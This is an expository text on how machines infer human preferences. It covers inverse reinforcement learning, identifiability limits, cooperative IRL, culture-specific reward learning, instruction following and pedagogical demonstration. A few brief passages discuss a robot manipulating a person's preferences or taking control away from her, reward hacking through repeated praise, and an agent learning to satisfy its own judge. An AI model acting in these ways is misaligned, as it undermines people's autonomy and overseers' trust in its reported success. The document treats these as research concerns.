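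For the third step, Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator does better than any alternative. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their original method, which looks for a reward under which the expert beats every other policy by a margin. But people make mistakes, so most researchers now assume that choices are noisy:

P(*a*) = exp(β*Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*a*′))

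The sum runs over all available actions *a*′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option for her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best option.

Suppose that Anna picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. Under this rule, the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(β × gap), where the gap is the value of tea minus the value of coffee. The observed ratio is 73/27, or about 2.7, which is roughly exp(1). So β × gap = 1, and several explanations fit:

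| β | Value of tea minus coffee | Anna, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Slightly prefers tea and chooses with some care |
| 0.1 | 10 | Much prefers tea but chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −1 | Prefers coffee and tends to pick what is worse for her |

Watching Anna choose a million times would let us estimate the 73% more precisely, but we could still infer only the product of β and the gap.

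Confusing the first two explanations is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong β, as long as it is positive, only scales the inferred reward up or down. The robot still ranks all possible courses of action correctly and brings tea. The scale matters if Anna and Ben want different drinks and the robot has time to make only one. Accepting the third explanation is much worse, because the robot would then bring coffee.

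### Why more observation doesn't settle the matter

Nobody would seriously suggest that Anna tries to get the drink she likes less. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither observation nor a preference for simple explanations is enough for a learner to rule this out.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts, a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. A learner observes only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*) = π. They assume that the learner has the full policy, which specifies exactly what the person would do in every situation, so any remaining difficulty can't come from a shortage of data.

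The observed behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. Acting cautiously doesn't protect a robot from this uncertainty. Whatever the robot does, under some reward function that fits the evidence, it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists face this kind of problem all the time, since endless theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Unfortunately, three absurd explanations are barely longer than that. In Anna's case:

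- she wants nothing, and simply behaves as she does
- she wants to do exactly what she does, and succeeds perfectly
- she wants to avoid doing what she does, and fails perfectly.

Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, the reversed planner combined with the reversed reward fits it too, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

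Finally, they argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, so the account would have to include answers to many disputed questions.

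Some of these steps are more secure than others. The claim that any reward fits has a one-line proof. The claims about simplicity depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They offer the last step as a conjecture, but the mirror image remains a problem even if that conjecture is false.

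### Assumptions and extra evidence

The obvious reply is to assume that people are more likely to choose what is better for them, which means that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to this. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine needs some too.

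Assuming a positive β isn't enough, though, because it treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic. Someone who buys cigarettes every day while trying to quit would look like someone who wants to smoke. Researchers have built more realistic models, for example of people who give too much weight to the immediate future. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors in the inferred reward and a better model reduced them. This suggests a model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

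Another reply is to use more kinds of evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She decides to call, which ends the round. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. Calling is rational either way, even though the two goals are exact opposites.

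It would help the learner to see how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. If Alice were a program with a variable that held an estimate of her chances based on the cards, it would also help to look at how she reached her decision. But the learner would have to know that the variable really stands for those chances and doesn't just have a suggestive name. This is the symbol grounding problem again, and it is harder for a human brain, which has no labelled variables.

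The learner could also ask. This doesn't strictly get round the argument, because the policy already includes everything Alice would say in reply to any question, but it lets the learner plausibly assume that people usually mean what they say. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses questions in a more limited way. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug might concentrate on keeping it level and forget about the laptop underneath. The robot identifies what the first demonstrations neglected and asks for new ones that take it into account. It then assumes a separate β for each feature in each set of demonstrations, so it doesn't treat a path over the laptop in the first set as strong evidence that the person doesn't mind spills.

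### When the ambiguity matters

Even if a person fits the noisy-choice model exactly, their behaviour doesn't reveal a unique reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the classic case, in which behaviour determines the reward only up to a "potential", a number Φ(*s*) attached to each situation. Adding γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ doesn't change which choices are best. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. Without discounting, this is like giving Anna 5 points when she enters the kitchen and taking them back when she leaves.

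Skalse and Abate proved that such ambiguities do no harm as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned the reward. If the person really does choose noisily, the robot ranks all policies correctly. Someone who always chose their favourite option would reveal less. If Anna always took tea, nobody could tell whether she'd rather have coffee or water when the tea ran out, but her occasional other choices show which comes second.

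The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Suppose a drinks machine has one button that gives tea half of the time and coffee the other half. Anna's behaviour shows that a press is worth 5 to her, but tea could be worth 10 and coffee 0, or the other way round. The difference doesn't matter with this machine, but if a new machine has a button for each drink, a robot that inferred the wrong values will bring the wrong drink every time. Skalse and Abate showed that none of the standard models guarantees a usable reward if actions have different consequences in even one situation, or if the robot discounts the future differently from the person. In the worst case, the inferred reward is as far from the true one as their measure allows.

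More varied observation can help here. Suppose Anna also uses a machine that gives tea 80% of the time, and a press of its button is worth 8 to her. Only values of 10 for tea and 0 for coffee fit both machines. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that data from environments with sufficiently different dynamics guarantee transfer, even if some ambiguity in the reward remains. Varied observation works only once someone has settled how Anna's choices relate to what she wants. It therefore doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, whose learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

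A learner can also be wrong about what the person believes or how patient she is. If Anna walks to a distant café because she doesn't know about the one next door, a robot that assumes she knows will conclude that she likes the walk or the distant coffee. Skalse and Abate found that even slight errors about the discount factor, which represents patience, or about the consequences of actions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Like their results on transfer, this finding shows that such errors are possible but not how often they occur.

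### Who should want the coffee?

Suppose a robot sees Anna reaching for the coffee and correctly infers that she wants some. Goal adoption means taking on a goal as one's own, rather than just knowing that someone else has it. The robot could adopt at least three different goals here: to have coffee itself, for Anna to have coffee, or for thirsty people to have something to drink.

The variables in the reward function decide which of these it gets:

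| The reward depends on whether… | The robot is alone with a full pot | Anna can't reach her cup | Anna has her coffee, but Ben is thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent using this reward has coffee | Takes a cup | Keeps the coffee | Keeps the coffee |
| Anna has coffee | Does nothing | Passes it to her | Does nothing |
| thirsty people have a drink | Does nothing | Passes it to her, if she's thirsty | Brings Ben a drink |

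A recording of Anna alone in the kitchen fits all three equally well, because Anna is both the agent and the thirsty person. More recordings of the same kind won't help, just as they didn't with the car's dashboard light, but a recording of Anna pouring a drink for Ben would help.

The right choice of variables depends on the task. A robot that learns to drive from Anna should keep its own car in the lane, not hers, so the first kind of reward suits driving and many other skills. A household assistant usually needs one of the other kinds.

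In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell used the coffee drinker to explain why a helpful robot shouldn't simply adopt a person's reward function as its own. Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. When Anna reaches for the coffee, the robot treats this as evidence of what she wants and tries to help her get it.

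This gives the robot a reason to ask questions. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that Anna wants coffee and a 40% chance that she wants tea. The right drink is worth 1 to her, the wrong one −1, and the annoyance of being asked −0.1. Bringing coffee straight away is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot asks. Once it is more than 95% sure, it does better to bring the drink without asking. Anna also has a reason to be informative, and she may do better by giving a demonstration meant to teach the robot than by acting as if she were alone.

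The game doesn't remove the earlier difficulties. The robot still needs a model of how Anna's behaviour reflects her wishes, and a wrong model can make it act confidently in ways that don't help her. The basic version also treats Anna's preferences as fixed and includes only one human, so it doesn't cover what the robot should do when Anna and Ben disagree.

Real preferences can change, and a machine may be able to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that manipulative advertisements lead people to buy a product, and that a naive system can then conclude that those people like it. A robot that isn't sure what a person wants might gain by making her easier to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann propose to detect such manipulation by checking whether an action leaves a person behaving in ways that serve her original reward badly. But the same reasoning implies that a robot could serve an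 irrational person best by taking control away from her. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet represent a person's right to decide for herself.

### Agents that learned altruism from two groups

If a robot can learn what one person values, perhaps it can also learn what a community values. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 300 people in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research described Latino culture as more collectivist, so the team expected the Latino participants to help more.

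Each participant controlled a chef in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, making as many onion soups as possible in 60 seconds. A second chef had to walk much further for onions and regularly called for help. The participant could leave an onion for this chef on a "cooperation bridge" between the two kitchens, but this took time away from making soup. The second chef was a computer program, though the participants didn't know that. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14.

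The researchers then cut the recordings into 2,958 short episodes, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when the onion went into a pot or onto the bridge. Only 476 ended on the bridge. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group, plus two for comparison, one from only the sharing episodes and one from only the cooking episodes. The algorithm adjusted each reward function until an agent trained on it visited each situation about as often as the people had. To measure altruism, the team divided the average reward along a sharing route by the average reward along a cooking route. The "Latino" agent scored higher than the "White" agent, and both scored between the sharing-only and cooking-only agents.

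Next, the team applied the same reward functions to six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. The "Latino" agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six. The learned difference therefore persisted across layouts, but the team compared the agents only with each other. Nobody has shown that people from the two groups would differ in the same way in those kitchens.

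A final test replaced onions with money. At each step, an agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. Both agents had a reward of 1 for having the resource themselves. The reward for the other agent having it was 0.27 for the "Latino" agent and 0.08 for the "White" one. The "Latino" agent donated more often.

However, the researchers did the generalising by hand, replacing "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource". As with the coffee, other variables would have fitted too. In the first round, the other chef was always at a disadvantage, so the recordings can't show whether participants valued helping others in general or only helping someone worse off. The recipient in the money game was also poorer, so that test doesn't separate the two either. An agent that cared about fairness would stop giving once it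 became the poorer one, but an agent that valued giving in general might not.

The group averages are also poor predictors of individual behaviour. Differences within each group were larger than the difference between them, with standard deviations of 0.28 for Latino and 0.21 for White participants. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the study, puts the difference between the groups at 0.40 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time. Ethnicity, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation. An agent trained on a group's average may not behave like any of its members. If half of a group always shared and the other half never did, the agent would learn to share about half of the time.

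Gender also complicates the comparison. Men shared more than women, and this effect was twice as large as the difference between the groups. About 48% of the Latino participants were men, compared with only 22% of the White participants. The difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers controlled for gender, so the imbalance doesn't fully explain it. But the agents learned from the recordings of everyone in each group, so some of the apparent cultural difference in their rewards may come from the larger share of men in the Latino group.

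The participants' behaviour also changed quickly. In the second round they played the disadvantaged chef, and half of them received help. Those who were helped shared more in the third round than in the first, while the others shared about the same amount, and the two ethnic groups no longer differed significantly. One minute of play may therefore reflect recent experience as much as lasting values. The setting matters too. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study in which Maasai men played an economic game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. An average amount of sharing also doesn't show whether people expect each other to share, which is what would make sharing a norm.

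### Learning each person's values separately

One way to avoid averaging is to learn what a value means separately from how much each person cares about it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a reward that has several components, one for each value. For person *i*, the total is

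*R*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₁*r*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₁ might measure how well an action serves safety and *r*₂ how well it serves speed. The weights *w* belong to the person, and the researchers call them a value system. Two people can agree about which road is safe and still choose different roads because their weights differ. The researchers' method learns both the measures and the weights from demonstrations and from comparisons in which someone picks the better of two courses of action. They contrast this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot may learn to behave as people want without any explicit account of the values involved.

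People still have to choose the list of values at the start. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems, one about firefighters and the other about drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Correlations between the values made the drivers' value systems harder to learn. If the fastest road is also the safest, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether she cares about speed or safety.

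## Instruction, advice and deliberate teaching

When a driver's fastest road is also the safest, her choice of road doesn't show whether she cares more about speed or safety, but she could say which. Instructions can also cover situations that no recording contains, such as what to do if the road floods. People can teach through their actions too, as when a cook slows down so that an apprentice can see how she holds the knife. When someone is teaching deliberately, a learner can draw conclusions from what she chose to say or show, and from what she left out.

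### Commands, descriptions and evaluations

Suppose a user wants the table-clearing robot to throw away a paper cup. She could give a command ("put that cup in the trash"), a description ("paper cups are trash") or, once the robot has acted, an evaluation ("good").

| | What the person conveys | What the learner still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Command | What to do now | How to do it, what it is for, and what to do with the next cup |
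| Description | A fact about the world or about what people value | Which actions follow from the fact |
| Evaluation | How good the robot's behaviour was | Which part of the behaviour she meant, and what would have been better |

A robot can obey the command without knowing anything about paper cups in general, but it will need another command for the next cup. The description covers every paper cup, but it is useless to a robot that can't turn a fact into a plan. Evaluations are the easiest for a person to give, because someone can recognise a well-cleared table without being able to explain how to clear one. But "good" might refer to the choice of bin, the gentle grip or the speed.

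The grammar of a sentence doesn't always show which of these the speaker intends. A user said "That's not trash" to Shi's robot as it held a bowl. The sentence has the form of a description, but the user also wanted the robot to put the bowl down.

Evaluations are also easy to misread, because reinforcement learning treats each "good" as reward to accumulate. If someone praises a robot for every step towards a door, the robot can earn endless praise by stepping back and forth. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) points out that people don't usually give rewards of the kind reinforcement learning assumes, and cites research by Mark Ho and others which concluded that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. On that view, "good" means roughly "yes, that way", and hearing it twice adds little.

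### When to give orders and when to explain

Sumers and colleagues worked out when a command is more useful than a description. In their setting, a guide advises a tourist picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds, each with a colour and a pattern that add to or subtract from its value. Every patch contains three kinds, and the tourist picks one. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. She can name a mushroom to pick or give the value of one feature, such as −2 for blue. If a patch doesn't contain the mushroom she names, the tourist picks at random from it.

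The best message depends on how many patches the tourist will visit alone, which the researchers call the horizon, *H*. The average value of a message per patch is

*U* = (1/*H*) × *U*(present) + (1 − 1/*H*) × *U*(future)

Suppose a command naming the best mushroom is worth 2 points in the first patch and an average of 0.4 in each later one, where that mushroom may be missing. A description is worth 1.2 points in the first patch and 0.8 in each later one. For a single patch, the command is better. Over three patches the two tie at 2.8 points, and on longer trips the description is better. In the researchers' simulations, guides with a long enough horizon even described a feature that made no difference in the first patch, because it mattered most in later ones.

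People seem to reason similarly. In an experiment, 99 participants each advised 28 tourists by choosing messages from menus. Almost all (96) used both commands and descriptions, favouring commands when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were two or four.

A learner can therefore get information from the type of message as well as its content. A command suggests that the speaker was thinking only of the present case, so the learner should infer little from it about other cases. Sumers and colleagues built a learner that estimates the speaker's horizon and reward function together. Given the participants' messages, its expected score was 0.94 points per later patch, compared with 0.79 for a learner that took every message literally and 0.83 and 0.91 for two learners that assumed a fixed horizon. The advice also reduced trial and error. When the learner then gathered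 mushrooms by itself, its first 25 choices fell 9.55 points short of the best possible total, compared with 12.14 for a learner without advice.

The model predicted that a guide who only wanted to steer the tourist would sometimes exaggerate, calling spots worth +2 when they are worth +1, so that the tourist would give them more weight. Participants regularly chose the true value instead. They apparently wanted the tourist to have correct beliefs as well as good mushrooms, and a learner that relied on their honesty could infer more from what they said.

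### How a machine learns to follow instructions

The mushroom learner knew from the start what "spotted" means and which mushroom each command referred to. A robot or game-playing agent usually has to learn how words relate to what it sees and does. The usual solution is a text-conditioned policy, π(*a* | *s*, *c*), in which the action *a* depends on the instruction *c* as well as the state *s*. Engineers can train it by behavioural cloning, with an instruction attached to each recording.

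In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) used this method to train an agent that plays video games from the screen image with a virtual keyboard and mouse. Some players recorded themselves and described afterwards what they had done. This takes little effort, but the description may not match what the player was trying to do. Someone who stumbles on a campfire while looking for wood might label the recording "go to the campfire". Other players therefore worked in pairs, with a "setter" calling out instructions and a "solver" controlling the game, so that the words came before the actions and caused them.

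The agent began as a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model. It trained on the game recordings, then by trial and error on tasks that a program could check for success. After this training, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, which had learned its instruction vocabulary from the recordings alone, and came close to experienced human players under the same time limits. Two versions of Gemini without the game training succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks, so understanding language was far from enough. The language model mainly widened the range of instructions the agent could follow. For example, the agent went to the red house when asked for the one "colored like a ripe tomato", and chopped down a tree when given an axe emoji and a tree emoji.

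Text-conditioned policies tend to ignore the text when the training recordings always show the same behaviour in a given scene. For this reason, earlier robots cleared away dishes that the user wanted left alone. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model with instructions that contradicted its training data. The robot had only seen people put rubbish in the trash and dishes in a separate bin, and the engineers asked for the reverse. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, which largely stuck to the usual arrangement.

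Text alone was not enough for another reversal, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, so the engineers added a second network that turns each instruction into pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards from the robot's cameras. The pictures also fill in details that people leave out. For example, a picture of the gripper on the fridge handle shows where to grip it, a detail missing from the instruction "Open the fridge door". Success rates often exceeded 90% on familiar tasks and ranged from 60% to 80% on unfamiliar ones, though the company admits that with so much training data it is hard to be sure which tasks are new.

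Copying recordings doesn't give an agent any way to judge whether it has done what the user asked, and it needs one to improve through practice. A programmer can write a test for a simple instruction such as "lift the cube". But many arrangements satisfy "build an L-like shape from red blocks", and writing a separate test for every sentence a user might say is hopeless. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a second network, the reward model, to do the judging:

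1. Engineers collect instructions, each paired with a scene that fulfils it.
2. An agent with a text-conditioned policy tries to carry out instructions, and the computer stores the scenes it produces.
3. The reward model learns to tell the engineers' examples from the agent's scenes.
4. The agent earns a point whenever the reward model rates the current scene as more likely than not to fulfil the instruction, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy.
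5. The process repeats from the second step.

The third step counts all of the agent's scenes as failures, even though more of them are successes as the agent improves. The reward model then learns to reject correct work, and the agent gets worse again. To fix this, the researchers left out the 75% of the agent's scenes that the reward model rated highest and treated only the rest as failures.

With this fix, the agent carried out 99.5% of its instructions, which came from a set of 990 about moving coloured shapes around a grid. An agent that learned from a hand-written test, with some extra training, reached 99.9%. The reward model also learned from the examples how the engineers used ambiguous words. For instance, the engineers had decided that "north from" meant the square immediately above, and the model learned this without being told. But with 8,000 examples the agent succeeded only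 about 60% of the time, and the best results took more than 100,000.

The reward model evaluates only the resulting scene, so it learns what the instruction requires, while the policy learns how to achieve it. If the environment changes and the old movements stop working, the same reward model can train a new policy without new examples.

With general-purpose models, researchers no longer need to train a judge from scratch. In *SIMA 2*, one copy of Gemini generates tasks for the agent and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never played. At first the agent passed less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed all of them.

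The same judge supplied both the training signal and those results, so the agent may partly have learned to satisfy the judge. In a second, more convincing test, the agent followed a person's instructions through the game's sequence of tools and buildings after practising on tasks that Gemini had invented. It got much further than before the practice and built a shelter within an hour.

Gemini had therefore taken over two jobs of a human teacher, giving commands and evaluating the results. It could also identify weak skills and set more tasks to practise them. This partly resembles what the psychologist Jerome Bruner called scaffolding, in which, as Kovač and colleagues summarize it, a caretaker gradually helps less and demands more of the child. The spoken coaching of π0.7 was a cruder version, in which a person gave instructions for every step and then stopped giving any. Even so, on the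 five tasks Physical Intelligence tried, the robot did roughly as well alone as with the coach.

### Advice as evidence

A policy that simply carries out instructions cannot discount a bad one. People usually treat advice as evidence and weigh it against what they see for themselves. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) modelled how people might do this and compared the model with human players in ten simple video games. The player moves a coloured square around a grid of other coloured squares without knowing which are deadly, which are useful or how to win.

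The model considers many possible sets of rules for the game, which the researchers call theories. Each theory *T* is a small program that can run as a playable game. Given the player's experience *E* and a piece of advice in language *L*, the probability of a theory is

P(*T* | *E*, *L*) ∝ P(*E* | *T*) × P(*L* | *T*) × P(*T*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(*T*) is the theory's probability before any evidence, which is higher for theories with fewer rules. P(*E* | *T*) measures how well the theory predicts what has happened so far. To estimate it, the computer tries the player's move 20 times from the same position in the candidate game and counts how often it gets the result the player saw.

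P(*L* | *T*) is the probability that someone who believed the theory would have written exactly this advice. No one has a formula for that, so the researchers used a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B. They prompted it with the theory's rules in plain English and a request to write advice for a new player. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could calculate how probable the real advice was as a reply.

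These probabilities are tiny, but only their ratios matter. Suppose the message is to avoid yellow. The language model might give it a probability of one in a billion under a theory that yellow is deadly, and one in 100 billion under a theory that yellow is harmless. The advice then favours the deadly theory by 100 to 1. If the player later touches yellow and survives, that experience outweighs the advice, because it would practically never happen if yellow were deadly.

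Even a game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible theories, so the model keeps only 20 at a time and improves them by changing one rule and checking whether the result fits the evidence better. The language model speeds this up by suggesting rules that match the advice. The game-playing model chooses actions to win according to its best theory, but it also seeks out objects about which its 20 theories differ. At the end, the same language model turns the best theory into advice for the next player.

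People played five games each, with 15 lives per game to get through four levels, and the researchers kept the data of 120 players. A third of them had only their own experience, a third also read a message from an earlier human player, and a third also read one from the model. Human advice reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. The language model playing by itself, without explicit theories, completed the first level in only three of the ten games and never completed a second level. Advice didn't significantly help it.

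Useful messages mainly warned players of dangers or gave them hints about hidden mechanisms. In four of the games, people and models who had read a warning died 37% to 67% less often. In a game that requires combining objects, players who knew about the combinations found them 43% to 83% faster. Advice helped least in games that depend on quick shooting and dodging, because a message can convey that the pink squares are the targets but not the timing needed to hit them. In the terms of the first section, words convey goals and rules well, but learners mostly have to acquire skills through practice or demonstration.

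About 11% of the human messages contained mistakes. In one game, a person and a model player read a false warning that the green squares were dangerous. Neither touched green in their first three rounds, while other players touched it five times on average. Two players are a very small sample, but under the formula such an error can last because a player who never touches green gathers no experience of it. P(*E* | *T*) is then the same whether green is deadly or harmless, so nothing counteracts the warning.

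Advice from the model helped people at least as much as advice from other people. The model learned more from model-written messages than from human ones. Human players wrote things like "orange is like terminator", which another person can use but the model could not. The comparison also favours the model's messages because the same language model wrote and interpreted them.

Colas and colleagues then tested whether knowledge could build up over generations, as it does in human cultures. They arranged artificial players in chains of ten. Each player had only two lives, received one message from the player before it, and wrote one for the next. Performance improved along the chain in eight of the ten games, in some cases reaching near mastery by the second generation. In the other two games, the first player had already mastered the task.

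In two of the eight games, later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In the game of combining objects, one wrong push can block progress permanently, so a player who knows all the rules may still fail within two lives. The other game can be won either by eliminating the attackers or by reviving damaged allies. Messages tended to describe only one strategy, which kept later players from trying the other. Later players received only one message, from one predecessor, and a player with several advisers might have heard of both strategies. The artificial players also had an easier start than a child or a robot would, since the computer gave them a list of the objects and their colours, and "yellow" already referred to something on that list.

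### Why this example?

Much teaching involves few words or none. In their theory of natural pedagogy, the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely propose that human infants are prepared for such teaching. Infants, they argue, take eye contact, their own name and the sing-song voice adults use with babies as signs that an adult is about to teach them something, and then treat what follows as general knowledge rather than as a fact about this adult or this moment.

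In an experiment by Katalin Egyed, Ildikó Király and Gergely, 18-month-olds saw an adult react with pleasure to one object and disgust to another. A different adult then asked for one of the objects. Toddlers whom the first adult had greeted and looked at tended to hand over the one she had liked, as if she had taught them which was good. Toddlers who had only watched her showed no such tendency, as if they had learned only about her taste. The signs of teaching thus seem to have affected whether toddlers took the preference to be hers alone or one that others share. A robot watching Anna with her coffee also has to work out whose preference it is seeing.

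A learner who knows that someone is teaching can also ask why the teacher chose this example and not another. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with even numbers. Someone drawing even numbers at random is as likely to get {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}, but a teacher would choose the second set, because a pupil who saw the first might think the lesson was about the number 2.

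The same reasoning applies to actions. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) imagine a robot that watches a person walk to learn whether it may cross the grass. The person's goal either allows only the pavement or allows both the pavement and the grass, and the robot considers these two goals equally likely. It then sees her take the pavement.

- **An ordinary observer** assumes that she is just walking. If her goal is "A only", she always takes A. If it is "A or B", she takes A half of the time. The probability of "A only" is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.
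- **A teacher** considers what an ordinary observer would conclude, and takes each path with a probability proportional to the confidence it would give that observer in the right goal. If the goal is "A or B", taking A would give the observer a confidence of 1/3 and taking B would give 1. She therefore takes A with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. If the goal is "A only", she always takes A.
- **An observer who assumes teaching** uses the teacher's probabilities. Seeing A, this observer gives "A only" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5.

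The observer is more confident because the person didn't walk on the grass. If the grass were fine and she had wanted to make that clear, she probably would have. The observer's confidence grows if the teacher chooses more carefully. A teacher who always picked the clearest path would never take A when both were fine, so an observer who saw her take A could be certain that the grass was not.

Ho and colleagues use the same rule for whole sequences of actions. The probability that a teacher shows the sequence *j* for the reward function *R* is

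P(show *j* | *R*) ∝ P(observer infers *R* | *j*)^α

where α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative sequences. In the example of the grass, α is 1.

They ran two experiments to see whether people teach like this. In the first, 59 people moved a marker across a grid with three possible goals. Some played only for points, while others showed a partner where the reward was. Several routes to a goal were equally short, but some ran towards two goals at once for most of the way. On the trials where the model predicted a difference, people who were showing took the less ambiguous route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for those who were playing. They did so even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

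In the second experiment, tiles came in three colours, and each colour could be safe or lose the player points. People who were just playing walked efficiently to the goal. Those who were teaching made detours over tiles of every safe colour and sometimes walked back and forth across them. They returned to a tile they had already crossed 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. The detours demonstrated that the colours were harmless, even though they didn't help the teachers reach the goal. The teachers won as many points as the others.

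Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of recordings to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are simply doing the task. It still estimated the rewards more accurately from the teachers' recordings, so a machine can benefit from teaching even when its algorithm doesn't account for it.

Children do seem to be aware of this, and it can lead them to explore less. In a 2011 study, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. An adult either announced that she would show how the toy worked and pulled a tube to make it squeak, or appeared to discover the squeak by accident. The children she had taught played with the toy for less time and discovered fewer of its other functions.

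The children's behaviour follows the same reasoning as the grass example. A teacher who knew that the toy could do more would have shown more, so there is probably nothing else to find. This conclusion is sound if the teacher is well informed and thorough, and it saves the child a fruitless search. Here it was wrong, and the children were less likely to discover that because they stopped exploring. Colas and colleagues compare them with the players who avoided the harmless green squares. Those players were misled by a false warning, whereas everything the adult showed the children was true and they were misled by what she left out.

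### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

A robot often can't tell whether a person is teaching it or just getting on with things. It may be wrong in either direction. In the example of the grass, suppose the robot pays a penalty equal to (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability it gave to the person's true goal. If both goals are equally common, the average penalties are as follows:

| | She isn't teaching | She is teaching |
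|---|---|---|
| The robot assumes she isn't | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| The robot assumes she is | 0.180 | 0.100 |

The worst result comes when the robot mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching. It infers too much from her keeping off the grass, when she may just have happened to take the pavement. Milli and Dragan proved that the four cases always rank in this order, though some may tie, in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof has three steps. If the person is teaching, the robot does best by assuming so. If the robot doesn't assume teaching, the person does at least as well by teaching as by acting normally. If the person isn't teaching, the robot does best by not assuming it.

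Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer not to assume teaching. The proof supports this if the aim is to avoid the worst case, but it doesn't show which assumption is better on average, since that depends on how often people teach. In the table, the robot does 0.013 worse than it would with the correct assumption when it wrongly assumes teaching, and 0.011 worse when it wrongly assumes no teaching. By these figures, the robot would do better to assume teaching if it expected more than about 55% of people to be teaching.

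The evidence from real people gives a stronger reason for caution. Milli and Dragan used the recordings from Ho's experiment with coloured tiles and compared how often each kind of robot identified the correct rewards. When people were just playing, the robot that assumed teaching did worse, as expected. But it had no advantage even when people were trying to teach, and did slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance.

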